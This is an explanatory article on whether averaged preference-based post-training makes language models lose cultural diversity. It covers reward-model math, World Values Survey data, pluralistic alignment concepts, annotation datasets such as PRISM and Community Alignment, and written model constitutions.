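# Does Averaged Post-Training Erase Cultural Differences in Language Models? The Argument, the Evidence and Pluralistic Alignment

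## Post-training, cultural values and the averaging argument

A large language model generates text piece by piece, drawing each piece from a probability distribution that depends on the text so far. In pretraining, developers fit the model to a very large body of text to produce a base model. In post-training, they tune the base model to behave as an assistant, and much of this tuning relies on human judgements about which answers are good. The people judging do not always agree, and developers usually pool their judgements into one score per answer. Critics argue that this pooling averages away disagreement between cultures and leaves the model with one set of values for everybody. Researchers who want models to keep a range of values call their aim pluralistic alignment.

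### From a base model to an assistant

Suppose somebody writes to a chatbot: "My father died last week. What do I tell my children about where he is now?" One good reply helps the parent say that the grandfather is with God and the family will meet him again. Another helps the parent say that his life has ended and he stays with them in their memories. Which reply suits a family depends a good deal on where it lives and what it believes. In the Pew Research Center report *Beliefs about the afterlife*, Evans, Lesage and colleagues (2025) found that 85% of Indonesians think there is definitely or probably life after death, compared with 38% of Swedes.

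A base model continues text, so it may respond to the parent's message with more of the parent's story. When it does produce consolation, it will sometimes produce one kind and sometimes the other. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* that the pretraining objective encourages a model to give a response about as often as the writers of its training text gave it. Those writers are not a representative sample of humanity, so a base model starts with a skewed mixture of views.

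The first step of post-training is usually supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect example answers and train the model to make each one as probable as possible given its prompt. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) notes that with one example per prompt and no limit on what the model can fit, the best solution gives that example a probability of one. If the example for the bereaved parent is secular, the model moves towards secular consolation. SFT can therefore narrow a model without anyone comparing answers or averaging votes.

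Next comes the reward model. Developers show annotators, the people who judge answers, two replies to the same prompt and record which one each annotator prefers. They then fit a model that gives every reply a number, r, so that the differences between the numbers predict the choices. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If 55% of annotators prefer the secular consolation and 45% the religious one, and the reward model fits that pair exactly, the secular reply scores about 0.2 higher. The gap is the same whether the annotators split along religious lines or were all nearly indifferent and chose almost at random. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the underlying assumption that annotators are interchangeable and that their conflicting choices are noisy observations of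 one shared truth.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts the reward model to work. The language model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model so as to maximise

average reward − (1/β) × KL(tuned model ‖ starting model).

The starting model is typically the one that SFT produced. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the tuned model's answer probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and the whole second term is the KL penalty. Without the penalty, the best a model could do would be to give the top-scoring reply every time. With it, the model keeps part of its earlier mixture. The optimisation strength β sets the balance: a larger β makes movement cheaper and lets the reward count for more. (Many papers on the next method use the symbol the other way round.)

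Direct preference optimisation (DPO) aims at the same objective but trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It still pools the comparisons, whoever made them, into one training run for one model.

### How researchers measure cultural values

Project GLOBE, a cross-national research programme, defines culture as the shared motives, values, beliefs, identities and interpretations of important events that come from a group's common experience and are passed down through generations. Cultural values in this sense are tendencies of groups, which researchers infer from individuals' survey answers. Most tests of cultural values in language models use existing surveys.

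The work discussed here draws most often on the World Values Survey, which began in 1981 and has covered almost 120 societies. In each, interviewers give a standard questionnaire to a nationally representative sample. The seventh wave ran from 2017 to 2022 and includes 97,220 respondents from 66 countries and territories, according to the documentation for the *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset* from GESIS, a German data archive. A typical question, number 164, is "How important is God in your life?", which respondents answer on a scale from 1 (not at all important) to 10 (very important).

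The survey catalogue IHSN's *Importance of God (Q164)* (2023) reports that 96.8% of respondents in Egypt chose 10 on a scale from 1 to 10. In the United States, 39.3% chose 10, 15.7% chose 1 and the rest were scattered between, according to IHSN's *Importance of God (Q164)* (2024). These figures are unweighted, so they describe the countries only roughly. They still show between-country variety, since the typical Egyptian and the typical American differ. They also show within-country variety in the United States, where respondents differ widely among themselves, but hardly any in Egypt. The American mean is about 6.7, yet only about one respondent in nine chose 6 or 7, so a country's average can be close to few of its people's answers.

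World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) explains how two political scientists, Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, condensed the survey's many questions into two dimensions. The first runs from traditional to secular-rational values and tracks how large a role religious doctrine plays in a society. The second runs from survival to self-expression values and tracks how free people are from obligations to kin when they plan their lives. The two consolations for the bereaved parent sit at opposite ends of the first dimension. The map is not entirely neutral, because its makers describe richer societies' shift towards secular and self-expression values as moral progress, which a devout reader might dispute.

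Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist, derived his six dimensions differently. He found the first four by comparing matched samples of employees across countries, and the other two came from later surveys. Dierking and colleagues summarise the dimensions using everyday choices from CDEval, a set of 2,953 two-option questions that GPT-4 wrote and research students checked.

| Dimension | Low end | High end |
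|---|---|---|
| Power distance | Defend your view against a team leader | Defer to the leader's judgement |
| Individualism | Put obligations to the group first | Put personal choice and goals first |
| Uncertainty avoidance | Leave travel plans open | Fix the itinerary in advance |
| Masculinity, or motivation towards achievement | Value relationships and work-life balance | Value career standing and earnings |
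| Long-term orientation | Weigh past and present commitments | Persist and save for future benefit |
| Indulgence | Curb recreation that seems excessive | Welcome recreation for its enjoyment |

GLOBE has nine dimensions and measures values and practices separately. Its respondents were over 17,000 middle managers in 62 cultures, so its scores cover a narrower part of each society than a national sample would.

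All of these instruments work best at the level of whole countries. Geert Hofstede's *The 6D model of national culture* compares its maps to rough climate maps and acknowledges that there can be "quite a bit of within-country variation". In Spain, Evans and colleagues found belief in life after death among 79% of adults who pray daily and 38% of those who pray less often, a gap nearly as wide as the one between Indonesia and Sweden. Knowing that a bereaved user is Spanish would therefore not be enough for a model to choose which consolation to offer.

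### The averaging argument

The case against pooled training has four parts, and each can fail separately.

1. People disagree about which answers are good, and the disagreement partly follows culture.
2. Training fits one score to each answer, whoever the user is.
3. Optimisation moves the model towards the answers with the highest scores.
4. Answers that only a minority favours therefore become rare or disappear.

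The core of the argument, as Shapira, Xiong and Singh put it in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, is that one reward model compresses plural judgements into a "single majoritarian compromise", and optimisation then concentrates the language model's behaviour around that compromise. "Averaging" is a loose word for this, because the reward model averages people's preferences for each answer rather than blending the two consolations into a half-religious one. Halpern and colleagues show that, under ideal conditions, it ranks answers by Borda score, the average probability that an annotator prefers an answer to a randomly drawn alternative. Optimisation then favours the answer with the highest reward.

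The argument took shape in 2023. That July, Casper and colleagues, in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, listed the problem that a single reward function cannot represent a diverse society. They classed it as a limitation of AI alignment in general, not only of RLHF, since anyone who builds one assistant for everybody has to decide how it answers questions that people would want answered differently, such as what to tell a bereaved parent. Other researchers objected the same year that the standard method treats human variation as noise. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) then connected the problem to social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions. Sorensen and colleagues proposed a testable hypothesis, that current alignment techniques can make a model's distribution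 of answers match a population's less closely.

Several papers restated the argument in 2026. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) appeals to Arrow's impossibility theorem, a 1950 result on the limits of voting rules, but concedes that its formal conditions do not carry over directly. Even taken loosely, the theorem supports only the claim that every way of pooling preferences involves a value choice, not that minority views vanish. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) criticizes the comparisons because they do not record how strongly an annotator preferred an answer or why. An annotator who slightly prefers the secular consolation is recorded the same way as one who is offended by the religious reply. According to the same paper, developers had not yet applied pluralistic methods to any broadly available model.

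The surveys leave little doubt that beliefs differ by culture, but they don't show which chatbot replies people prefer. A parent with no faith, for example, may still want a reply that uses religious words for a child whose grandmother is devout. To learn which replies people prefer, researchers have to ask them to compare actual replies.

Critics of the single score often leave out that a reward model scores an answer together with its prompt. If the parent mentions that the family goes to Mass, annotators will tend to favour the religious reply, and a pooled reward model can learn that preference. But it cannot respond to anything the prompt omits. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) objects that developers apply the same values to every user "regardless of cultural or moral context". The pooled score makes this likely for users who don't state their background, but for users who do,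 the objection holds only if training has also weakened the model's ability to act on that information.

When optimisation is weak (low β), the KL penalty preserves much of the starting mixture, and a minority answer with a slightly lower score becomes only somewhat rarer. Halpern and colleagues warn that when β is large, even a small gap in score can shift a great deal of probability. The conclusion therefore depends on how strongly developers optimise.

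Cultural slant may also have causes other than averaging. A model may favour secular consolation because its pretraining text did, because the people who wrote the SFT examples did, or because most annotators came from a few places. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* itself attributes the slant in model outputs to incomplete training data and a narrow pool of evaluators. A more representative sample of people would at least partly address both problems and change which preferences prevail, but training would still average those preferences. *Hidden Consensus* (2026), which deals with Malaysian culture, argues that even a diverse pool of annotators can yield a reward model with one view if their disagreement is reduced to a single number.

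### Four meanings of "collapse"

Researchers use "collapse" for several kinds of narrowing, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

Default collapse means that a model's answers concentrate on one perspective when the prompt doesn't specify one. A model that answers the bereaved parent in secular terms nearly every time has a collapsed default on that question, whether or not it argues for secularism. Dierking and colleagues observe that a default can also show in framing, such as which views a reply mentions. They do not treat a narrow default as a fault in itself. Post-training is meant to make good behaviour reliable and bad behaviour rare, and a fixed fallback is useful when the model has no information about the user, provided that the user can override it.

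Steerability is how faithfully a model adopts a stated perspective when told to. A model loses steerability when such instructions work less well, so that the requested perspective appears only under stronger or less natural prompting, or never. In principle, steerability loss is independent of having a narrow default. For example, an assistant might offer recipes with meat by default but switch at once on learning that the user is vegan. Its default is narrow, but it is fully steerable, so the default does this user little harm.

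The remaining two meanings concern the variety in a model's picture of people, and researchers usually test them by having the model answer survey questions as people from various countries. A model loses between-country variety when its simulated Egyptians and simulated Americans give much the same answers about the importance of God. It loses within-country variety when its simulated Americans all give similar answers, whether or not they differ from the simulated Egyptians. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, calls this second failure consensus collapse, the compression of a group's answers towards one stereotype. Ziaei measures it with a dispersion ratio, which is the standard deviation of the model's simulated answers divided by that of the real ones. A ratio of 1 means that the two spreads match, and 0.5 means that the simulated answers have half the spread of the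 real ones.

A model can preserve the difference between countries while losing the variation within one. On question 164, the American answers have a standard deviation of about 3.4. Suppose a model's simulated Americans all answered between 6 and 8, with a mean of 6.7, and nearly all its simulated Egyptians answered 10. The national averages and the difference between them would be right, but the American dispersion ratio would be below 0.3. The simulated sample would include no Americans for whom God matters most and none for whom God does not matter at all. A study that compared only country averages would not detect this collapse.

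### Three forms of pluralism, on one question

Sorensen and colleagues introduced the terms the field uses for what a model might do instead, and the parent's question about where the grandfather is now can illustrate each one.

Overton pluralism means giving the range of reasonable views on a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that a public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. An Overton-pluralistic reply would tell the parent that many families say he is with God, that some say he remains near them as an ancestor, and that others say his life is over and his memory is what they keep. It is hard to decide which views to include, because too wide a range gives false balance to views with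 little support. A grieving parent may also not want a survey of opinion.

Steerable pluralism means that a model faithfully adopts a specified perspective. For example, it helps the parent talk about heaven when told that the family is Catholic, and leaves heaven out when told that the family is secular. Someone must decide which perspectives a model may adopt, since few people want one that will adopt any hateful view on request. The model may also caricature people, because a label as broad as "Catholic" covers people with very different beliefs.

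Distributional pluralism means that a model gives answers in the same proportions as a particular population. If we use beliefs about the afterlife as a proxy for preferred replies, a model matched to Sweden would talk about life after death in about 38% of its replies to the parent's question, and a model matched to Indonesia in about 85%. Chance would then decide which kind of reply a single mourner gets. Distributional pluralism is better suited to tasks such as simulating a population or piloting a survey, where the goal is to reproduce the spread of answers.

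A claim of distributional pluralism is meaningful only if it specifies the population. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, show why the choice of population matters with a hypothetical country of two equal groups, in which 80% of one group and 20% of the other prefer a certain answer. A model that swaps the two groups' preferences still matches the national figure of 50% but misrepresents both groups.

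## Where the preference signal comes from

The developer chooses the annotators, the answers they compare and how they record their choices before a reward model pools their judgements. Some developers also use an AI judge that applies written rules in place of annotators. Any of these choices can keep a view out of the data, and even a fair method of pooling cannot restore it.

### Who judges, and in what role

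In 2022, OpenAI's researchers described training InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on human comparisons, and acknowledged that they were aligning it to their own preferences. They wrote the instructions for annotators, answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room and tended to turn away annotators who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. This test screens out careless annotators, but it can also screen out careful ones with different values. The same year, Anthropic's researchers mostly let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, and chose workers for the sophistication and variety of their conversations rather than for agreement with the researchers.

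*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) uses cases like these to ask why a developer should give annotators' judgements any weight. Annotators may be an extension of the developer, deciding cases as the developer would if it had more time, in which case the developer can overrule them freely. They may instead supply evidence about a fact or about what a community believes. Or they may have authority as a representative sample of the public, with some right to decide how the system behaves even where the developer disagrees. Coyne compares such a group to a "mini-legislature". Each role calls for different annotators and a different way of handling disagreement.

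| Role of the annotators | Whom to choose | What to do with disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Extension of the developer | People who judge as the developer would | Treat it as error; one verdict per item is usually enough |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Treat it as error; one verdict is usually enough |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Keep the percentages, because the division is the finding |
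| Authority | A random, representative group | Settle it by a fair procedure; majority rule is one candidate |

The complaint that training erases cultural disagreement therefore does not apply to a developer who only wants annotators to extend its own judgement. Pooling serves that aim well, though one can still object to the aim itself. The complaint applies when a developer claims to be learning what the public thinks, or deferring to it, but removes outliers and treats dissent as noise. Coyne suggests that this mismatch helps explain why minority preferences disappear. It can also mislead the public about who is responsible, since a company may appear to have handed a decision to others while keeping most of the control.

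Real projects often mix the roles. Anthropic's team, for example, relied on its crowdworkers' independent judgement but ran a chat channel where they could discuss hard cases with the researchers. Vague instructions cause a related problem. An annotator told to check that answers are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" may report a personal opinion, guess at company policy or guess what most people would say. Some of the disagreement in the data will then come from annotators answering different questions, so not all of it is cultural.

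Coyne recommends different procedures for different qualities. Developers could decide an assistant's tone themselves, ask experts about medication doses, survey communities about offensive language and let a representative body decide politically controversial questions. The bereaved parent's question is hard to assign to any of these procedures, because no expert can settle it and a vote among strangers seems a poor basis for what one family tells its children. A representative body could more reasonably decide what the assistant should do when it knows nothing about the family, and how easily the parent can change that behavior.

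### Which answers they see

An annotator can only choose from the answers shown. Developers usually generate these answers by having a language model respond to the same prompt several times, or by asking several models. If all the answers console a grieving parent in secular terms, a devout annotator still has to pick one, perhaps the warmest or the clearest. That choice then enters the data as a preference for a secular reply. Recruiting additional devout annotators would only add more records of the same kind.

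How often this happens depends on how far models' usual answers differ from what people want. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for writing help or travel advice, in a local language. Each prompt came with four answers. The researchers chose three that differed on a value dimension, of which two leaned in opposite directions and one was balanced. The fourth was the default answer of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a model from Meta, where most of the researchers worked.

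For 70% of the prompts, the answers differed along one of the two Inglehart–Welzel dimensions, traditional versus secular-rational values or survival versus self-expression values. A choice counted as 1 if the answer was secular-rational or self-expressive, 0.5 if it was balanced and 0 if it was traditional or survival-oriented. Each person's score on a dimension was the average of these values. In all five countries, the scores clustered around the middle, but a substantial share of people fell clearly into each of the four quadrants. People in the same country therefore also differ in which chatbot answers they prefer, which surveys of belief could only suggest.

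Zhang and colleagues then had 21 leading open and commercial models answer the same prompts freely, 20 times each. A judge built on GPT-4o compared every answer with the balanced one that people had seen. On the hand-picked answers, whose leanings the researchers knew, the judge was right 80% to 91% of the time, depending on the language and dimension. In English, all 21 models scored almost exclusively in the secular-rational and self-expression quadrant. The slant was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival-oriented answers.

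The English answers matched 41% of human preference scores. The researchers took the lowest model score on each dimension and counted the people who scored at or above both. The other 59% scored below the lowest model score on at least one dimension, meaning they were more traditional, more survival-oriented or both. The measure is lenient in one direction, because it counts even a person far more secular than any model as matched.

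Two features of the design probably exaggerate the contrast. If the prompts divided evenly between the two dimensions, each person's score on a dimension rested on about seven choices. Someone choosing at random among the three hand-picked answers would often score as low as 0.35 or as high as 0.65, so part of the spread among people is chance. The main analysis also left out every case in which a person preferred the Llama answer, which was what a model says by default. But chance doesn't explain why people's scores centre on the balanced answers while every model's scores lie to one side. The survey measured only finished models, so we can't tell from it which stage of training produced the slant.

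### How candidates limit what training can teach

For preference data, it matters most whether a set of candidates includes at least one answer of a given kind. Zhang and colleagues drew sets of four, usually the most that annotators see. On average across the models, only 15% of the sets contained a traditional answer and 30% a survival-oriented one. If every answer had the same chance of being traditional, the 15% figure would mean that about one answer in 25 was. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, did not reliably help. It varied the wording more, but not necessarily the values.

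To find out how this affects training, the researchers used PRISM, a dataset that Hannah Kirk and colleagues published in 2024. This was a demanding test because PRISM's annotators are demographically balanced, its conversations concern values, and its opening candidate responses came from 21 models. If a model trained on PRISM did not learn to prefer traditional answers, unrepresentative annotators or irrelevant topics would be unlikely to explain the failure.

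They replaced the choices of PRISM's annotators with those of a GPT-4o judge. In each run, the judge picked the candidate answer closer to one named value, such as traditional values. They tried to teach that value to two Llama models in four ways: showing the model ten examples in its prompt, SFT on the chosen answers, DPO, and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). In GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a prompt and learns from how each one scores relative to the rest. They counted a method as successful if the judge rated the adapted model's answers closer to the value than the original model's.

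With the original PRISM candidates, the three methods that retrain the model won close to half of these contests, about what chance would give. Prompting with examples did not steer the models effectively either. Results were no better when one Llama model had generated all the candidates independently.

This experiment matters for the averaging argument because it involved no averaging across people. A single judge applied a single value to every comparison, so there was no disagreement to pool and no minority to outvote. Training still could not teach the value, because the candidates seldom differed on it. A study that finds a secular slant in a model trained on such data can't attribute the slant to averaging without first ruling this out. (Near-duplicate candidates can also distort the rewards that a model fits, which is a separate problem.)

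As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which an answer becomes less likely to join a set that already contains a similar one. To do this, they asked one model to write four responses at once "that represent diverse values", without naming any values. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented answer rose from 30% to 53%. Models retrained on these candidates won roughly 70% to 90% of their contests. One model prompted this way gave better training data than 21 models sampled independently.

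The models had a narrow default rather than a lack of knowledge, since they could evidently write traditional answers but rarely did so unasked. Developers often use existing assistants to write the candidate responses for new preference data, so this narrow default can pass from one generation of models to the next.

Even with this improvement, two sets in five still lacked a traditional answer, and what counts as "diverse" depends on the model that writes the candidates. The same judge labelled the training data and scored the results, so the win rates measure how well a model learned to match the judge's labelling of traditional values. On 120 PRISM comparisons that the researchers labelled by hand, the judge matched their labels 85.8% of the time on traditional against secular-rational values and 78.3% on survival against self-expression. None of these figures measure whether a devout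 user would like the new answers.

### What PRISM and Community Alignment cover

Zhang and colleagues used the method to build a public dataset, Community Alignment. Its annotators are a different group from the 15,000 people in the survey. A data-labelling company hired them at $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. In the first turn of each conversation, they saw three answers that a model had written to differ from one another, plus a default Llama answer. The table compares the dataset with PRISM and HH, the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons from Anthropic's 2022 work. The figures come from Zhang and colleagues, who naturally chose features on which their dataset does well.

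| | HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Groups balanced by age, gender and ethnicity | None | US and UK (473 people) | US, France, Italy, Brazil and India (2,215 people) |
| Median comparisons per annotator | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |
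| Annotators' comments | None | On whole conversations | On single comparisons (44% of them) |

In HH, each annotator made nearly 1,500 comparisons on average, so the tastes of 115 people strongly influence the data. In both HH and PRISM, only one person judged each prompt, so the averaging happens across prompts, when the reward model fits a single function to all the data. If one annotator prefers a religious consolation and another prefers a secular one on a similar prompt, the reward model blends their choices. Researchers cannot easily tell from such data whether the two people disagreed or whether their prompts differed in some way that mattered. The 2,582 shared prompts in Community Alignment let researchers observe disagreement directly.

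PRISM is still useful for studying differences between people because, unlike HH, it records who made each choice. Community Alignment does too, and it has more choices from each person, but none of its five countries is in Africa, the Middle East or East Asia. Egypt, where nearly everyone in the World Values Survey gave God the highest importance, is missing, as is Indonesia. Community Alignment's annotators are also matched to their countries on fewer characteristics than the people in the survey, so its percentages are weaker evidence of what a whole country prefers.

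### How annotators record a judgement

A choice between two answers leaves out a lot of what the annotator thought. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025, presented at AAAI 2026), Ali, Zhao and colleagues collected fuller judgements, then discarded parts of them to see what difference it made. Their 1,095 participants, from the United States and Germany, each rated five answers to prompts about gender, using a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. Some answers were offensive because they came from a model without safety training.

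Raters of the same answer gave different ratings in 85.3% of cases. Some of the differences were between groups. Men rated answers 18% less toxic than women did, conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. But people within each group also disagreed. Their agreement on toxicity was only between 0.33 and 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Participants also rated as toxic 20.8% of the same answers they found emotionally aware.

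In the first experiment, Ali and colleagues used DPO to tune seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on equal amounts of feedback from contrasting groups. GPT-4o-mini, whose ratings had matched those of human experts 85% of the time, scored the results. Models tuned on feedback from liberals scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those tuned on feedback from conservatives, and models tuned on feedback from White participants scored 0.046 higher than those tuned on feedback from Black participants. Models tuned on feedback from women scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those tuned on feedback from men. The differences were statistically significant and consistent across the seven models, so the choice of annotators affects what a model learns.

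The effects are small, though. Tuning on the full set of toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, about seven times the gap between tuning on women's and men's feedback. GPT-4o-mini also scored every model against the same standard of emotional awareness, so a lower score for a model tuned on conservatives' ratings means that it met that standard less well. Conservatives might still have preferred that model, but they were not asked. The experiment also did not compare American with German feedback, so its evidence concerns groups within two Western countries rather than differences between cultures.

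The team next varied the rating scale. Training on five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, on three-point ratings by 0.225 and on two-point ratings by 0.198. They conclude that coarse scales waste information. That is plausible, but the two-point version also dropped every neutral rating, so those models had less data to learn from.

The test of how to handle disagreement is the most relevant to averaging. Ali and colleagues prepared the toxicity ratings in five ways and tuned models on each version.

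| Ratings used for training | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | 0.242 |
| The average rating for each answer | 0.229 |
| The majority rating | 0.158 |
| One rater's rating | 0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating worked about 53% better than taking the majority view, which is the result the authors stress, but averaging did almost as well as keeping everything. If one of three raters finds an answer highly toxic, the average changes but the majority vote does not. On this evidence, taking majorities or requiring consensus did more harm than averaging. The amount of data probably explains some of the pattern, especially the poor result for consensus, since raters seldom agreed completely. It explains less of the gap between averages and majorities, because both give at most one label per answer.

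Each of the five versions produced a single model, which the researchers judged by how far its toxicity fell. None of these models was meant to give answers from several perspectives. Keeping disagreement in the data made the resulting model less toxic, but the experiment did not measure whether its answers expressed a wider range of values.

The study also compared two training methods, DPO and GRPO. With the same amount of data, training for low toxicity and emotional awareness together reduced toxicity by 0.159 under DPO and by only 0.020 under GRPO. This difference is larger than any that came from changing the group of annotators. Two developers could therefore train on the same people's ratings with different algorithms and get noticeably different models.

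### Written rules and AI judges

Developers can also replace human annotators with a language model that ranks the candidate answers, a much cheaper method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. In Constitutional AI, a version that Anthropic's researchers described in 2022, the model ranks answers by applying a list of written principles. Coyne analyses this as a mixture of roles, in which the people who write the principles extend their own judgement through them, while the model supplies something closer to evidence because it learned what words like "harmful" mean from its pretraining text. Any cultural slant in that text can then influence the ranking, even when the principle is neutral.

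Written documents are now central to training at two leading laboratories. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the current version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, dates from January 2026. It describes itself as the "final authority" on the company's vision for Claude, with which all other guidance and training should be consistent. It generally favours good judgement over strict rules, and says that "good values" does not mean a fixed set of correct values. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026), a Bloomberg report, says that Anthropic uses the text directly to create synthetic training data and to rank responses. Claude itself writes many kinds of that data.

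OpenAI's counterpart is its Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says it trains models towards the document and evaluates them against it. Dozens of employees have contributed text, staff from across the company approve changes, and public feedback has prompted many of the changes. The latest version, introduced on 29 October 2026 in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, arranges the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged it similar to the previous version in philosophy and in practice.

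Pooled human votes therefore don't fully explain the preference signal at these laboratories, though human comparisons may still matter. OpenAI stresses that different aspects of behaviour often need different training techniques, and a document can guide human annotators as well as an AI judge, much as the InstructGPT instructions did. A specification also describes a goal that training may miss. When OpenAI released the October version, it acknowledged that its current models did not yet fully reflect the document and said it was exploring new training methods, according to a Reuters story relayed in 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026). A finished model's values may come from a mix of pretraining text, human choices, AI rankings and written rules, in proportions that outsiders can't work out from its answers.

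Where a written rule supplies the signal, the developer never collects the public's conflicting preferences, so it has none to average. The AI judge still gives each answer one score and optimisation still favours high scores, so a model's default can narrow just as much. A more diverse group of annotators would not widen it. Ali and colleagues criticise Constitutional AI for bypassing human disagreement by fixing its principles in advance, which they say may impose a narrow set of values.

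People can read a rule and argue with it, whereas a reward model's compromise is hidden in its parameters. OpenAI defends its Model Spec on this ground, since people will not all agree on one morally correct answer to many of the questions its models face. A rule can also require flexibility. The Model Spec has a small set of fixed limits and a larger set of defaults that users can override. The October version adds guidance on using earlier conversations and stored memories to understand what a person wants, and a default of following relevant social norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). If the bereaved parent had once mentioned going to Mass, a model that followed this guidance well could take that into account. If the parent had mentioned nothing, the model would have to decide which community's norms were relevant. It would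 have to do so even if members of the public had helped write the rules, as some developers have asked them to.

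## How one reward model combines people who disagree

When annotators disagree, fitting one reward model to their choices works like an election, even if the developer never thought about voting rules. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes loss functions, the formulas that training minimises, as implicit rules for combining preferences. The standard loss corresponds to the Borda count, a voting rule that does not always favour the majority.

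### From comparisons to scores

Write σ(t) for 1 / (1 + e^−t), so that the Bradley–Terry probability of preferring answer y to answer z is σ(r(y) − r(z)). To find the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, training minimises the sum, over all comparisons, of

log(1 + e^−(r(preferred) − r(rejected))).

This loss is 0.13 if the preferred answer scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, 0.69 if the scores are equal and 2.13 if the preferred answer scores 2 points lower. Training therefore raises the scores of preferred answers and lowers those of rejected ones, with the largest changes when the rejected answer currently scores higher. When annotators disagree about a pair, their choices move the scores in opposite directions, and the scores settle where these changes cancel out.

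Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the scores then rank the answers by Borda score. The central equation already appears in Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof for a single prompt, assuming unlimited comparisons, candidates drawn independently, and a reward model that can give each answer any score. Let q(z) be the share of answer z among the candidates, and P(y ≻ z) the share of annotators who prefer y to z.

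1. The average loss is −Σ q(y) q(z) P(y ≻ z) log σ(r(y) − r(z)), summed over all ordered pairs of answers.
2. Raise r(y) slightly and look at the comparisons between y and z. Where y wins, the loss falls at a rate of 1 − σ(r(y) − r(z)). Where y loses, it rises at a rate of σ(r(y) − r(z)). Weighting these rates by how often y wins and loses gives a net rate of σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z), which is the predicted win rate minus the real one.
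3. At the minimum, a slight change in r(y) makes no difference to the loss, so these gaps must cancel out across all the rivals of y: Σ q(z) P(y ≻ z) = Σ q(z) σ(r(y) − r(z)).
4. The left side is the Borda score of y. The right side is a function of r(y) that is the same for every answer and always increases with r(y). An answer therefore has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

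The third step also shows that the fit matches each answer's average win rate, though its predictions for individual pairs can all be wrong.

### A compromise can beat the majority's favourite

Suppose annotators compare three replies to the bereaved parent. Reply A describes heaven in detail. Reply B says plainly that the grandfather's life has ended. Reply C says that he is at peace and that the family will always love him, which most believers and non-believers could accept. Fifty-five percent of the annotators rank B first, then C, then A. The other 45% rank C first, then A, then B. The replies come up equally often, and annotators always choose the reply they rank higher.

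B wins 55% of its comparisons with each rival, so its Borda score is 0.55. C wins 45% of its comparisons with B, but everyone prefers it to A, so its score is (0.45 + 1) / 2 = 0.725. A wins 45% against B and none against C, so its score is 0.225. C therefore receives the highest reward, although a majority ranks B first.

Solving the equations in the proof gives C a score about 0.53 above B's, and B a score about 0.99 above A's. From these scores, the reward model predicts that 63% of annotators prefer C to B and 82% prefer C to A. The actual figures are 45% and 100%, so the two errors cancel out in C's average.

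If annotators see only B and C, B wins by 55% to 45%. With two answers, the Borda score is the share of the vote, so the larger group always wins, however slight its preference. Adding A, which nobody ranks first, changes the winner from B to C. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example with five people choosing a colour. Three rank blue above red above green, and two rank red above green above blue. Red wins seven pairwise votes and blue six, although most of the five prefer blue. The paper treats this as a defect and argues that a model should return the majority's favourite when there is one.

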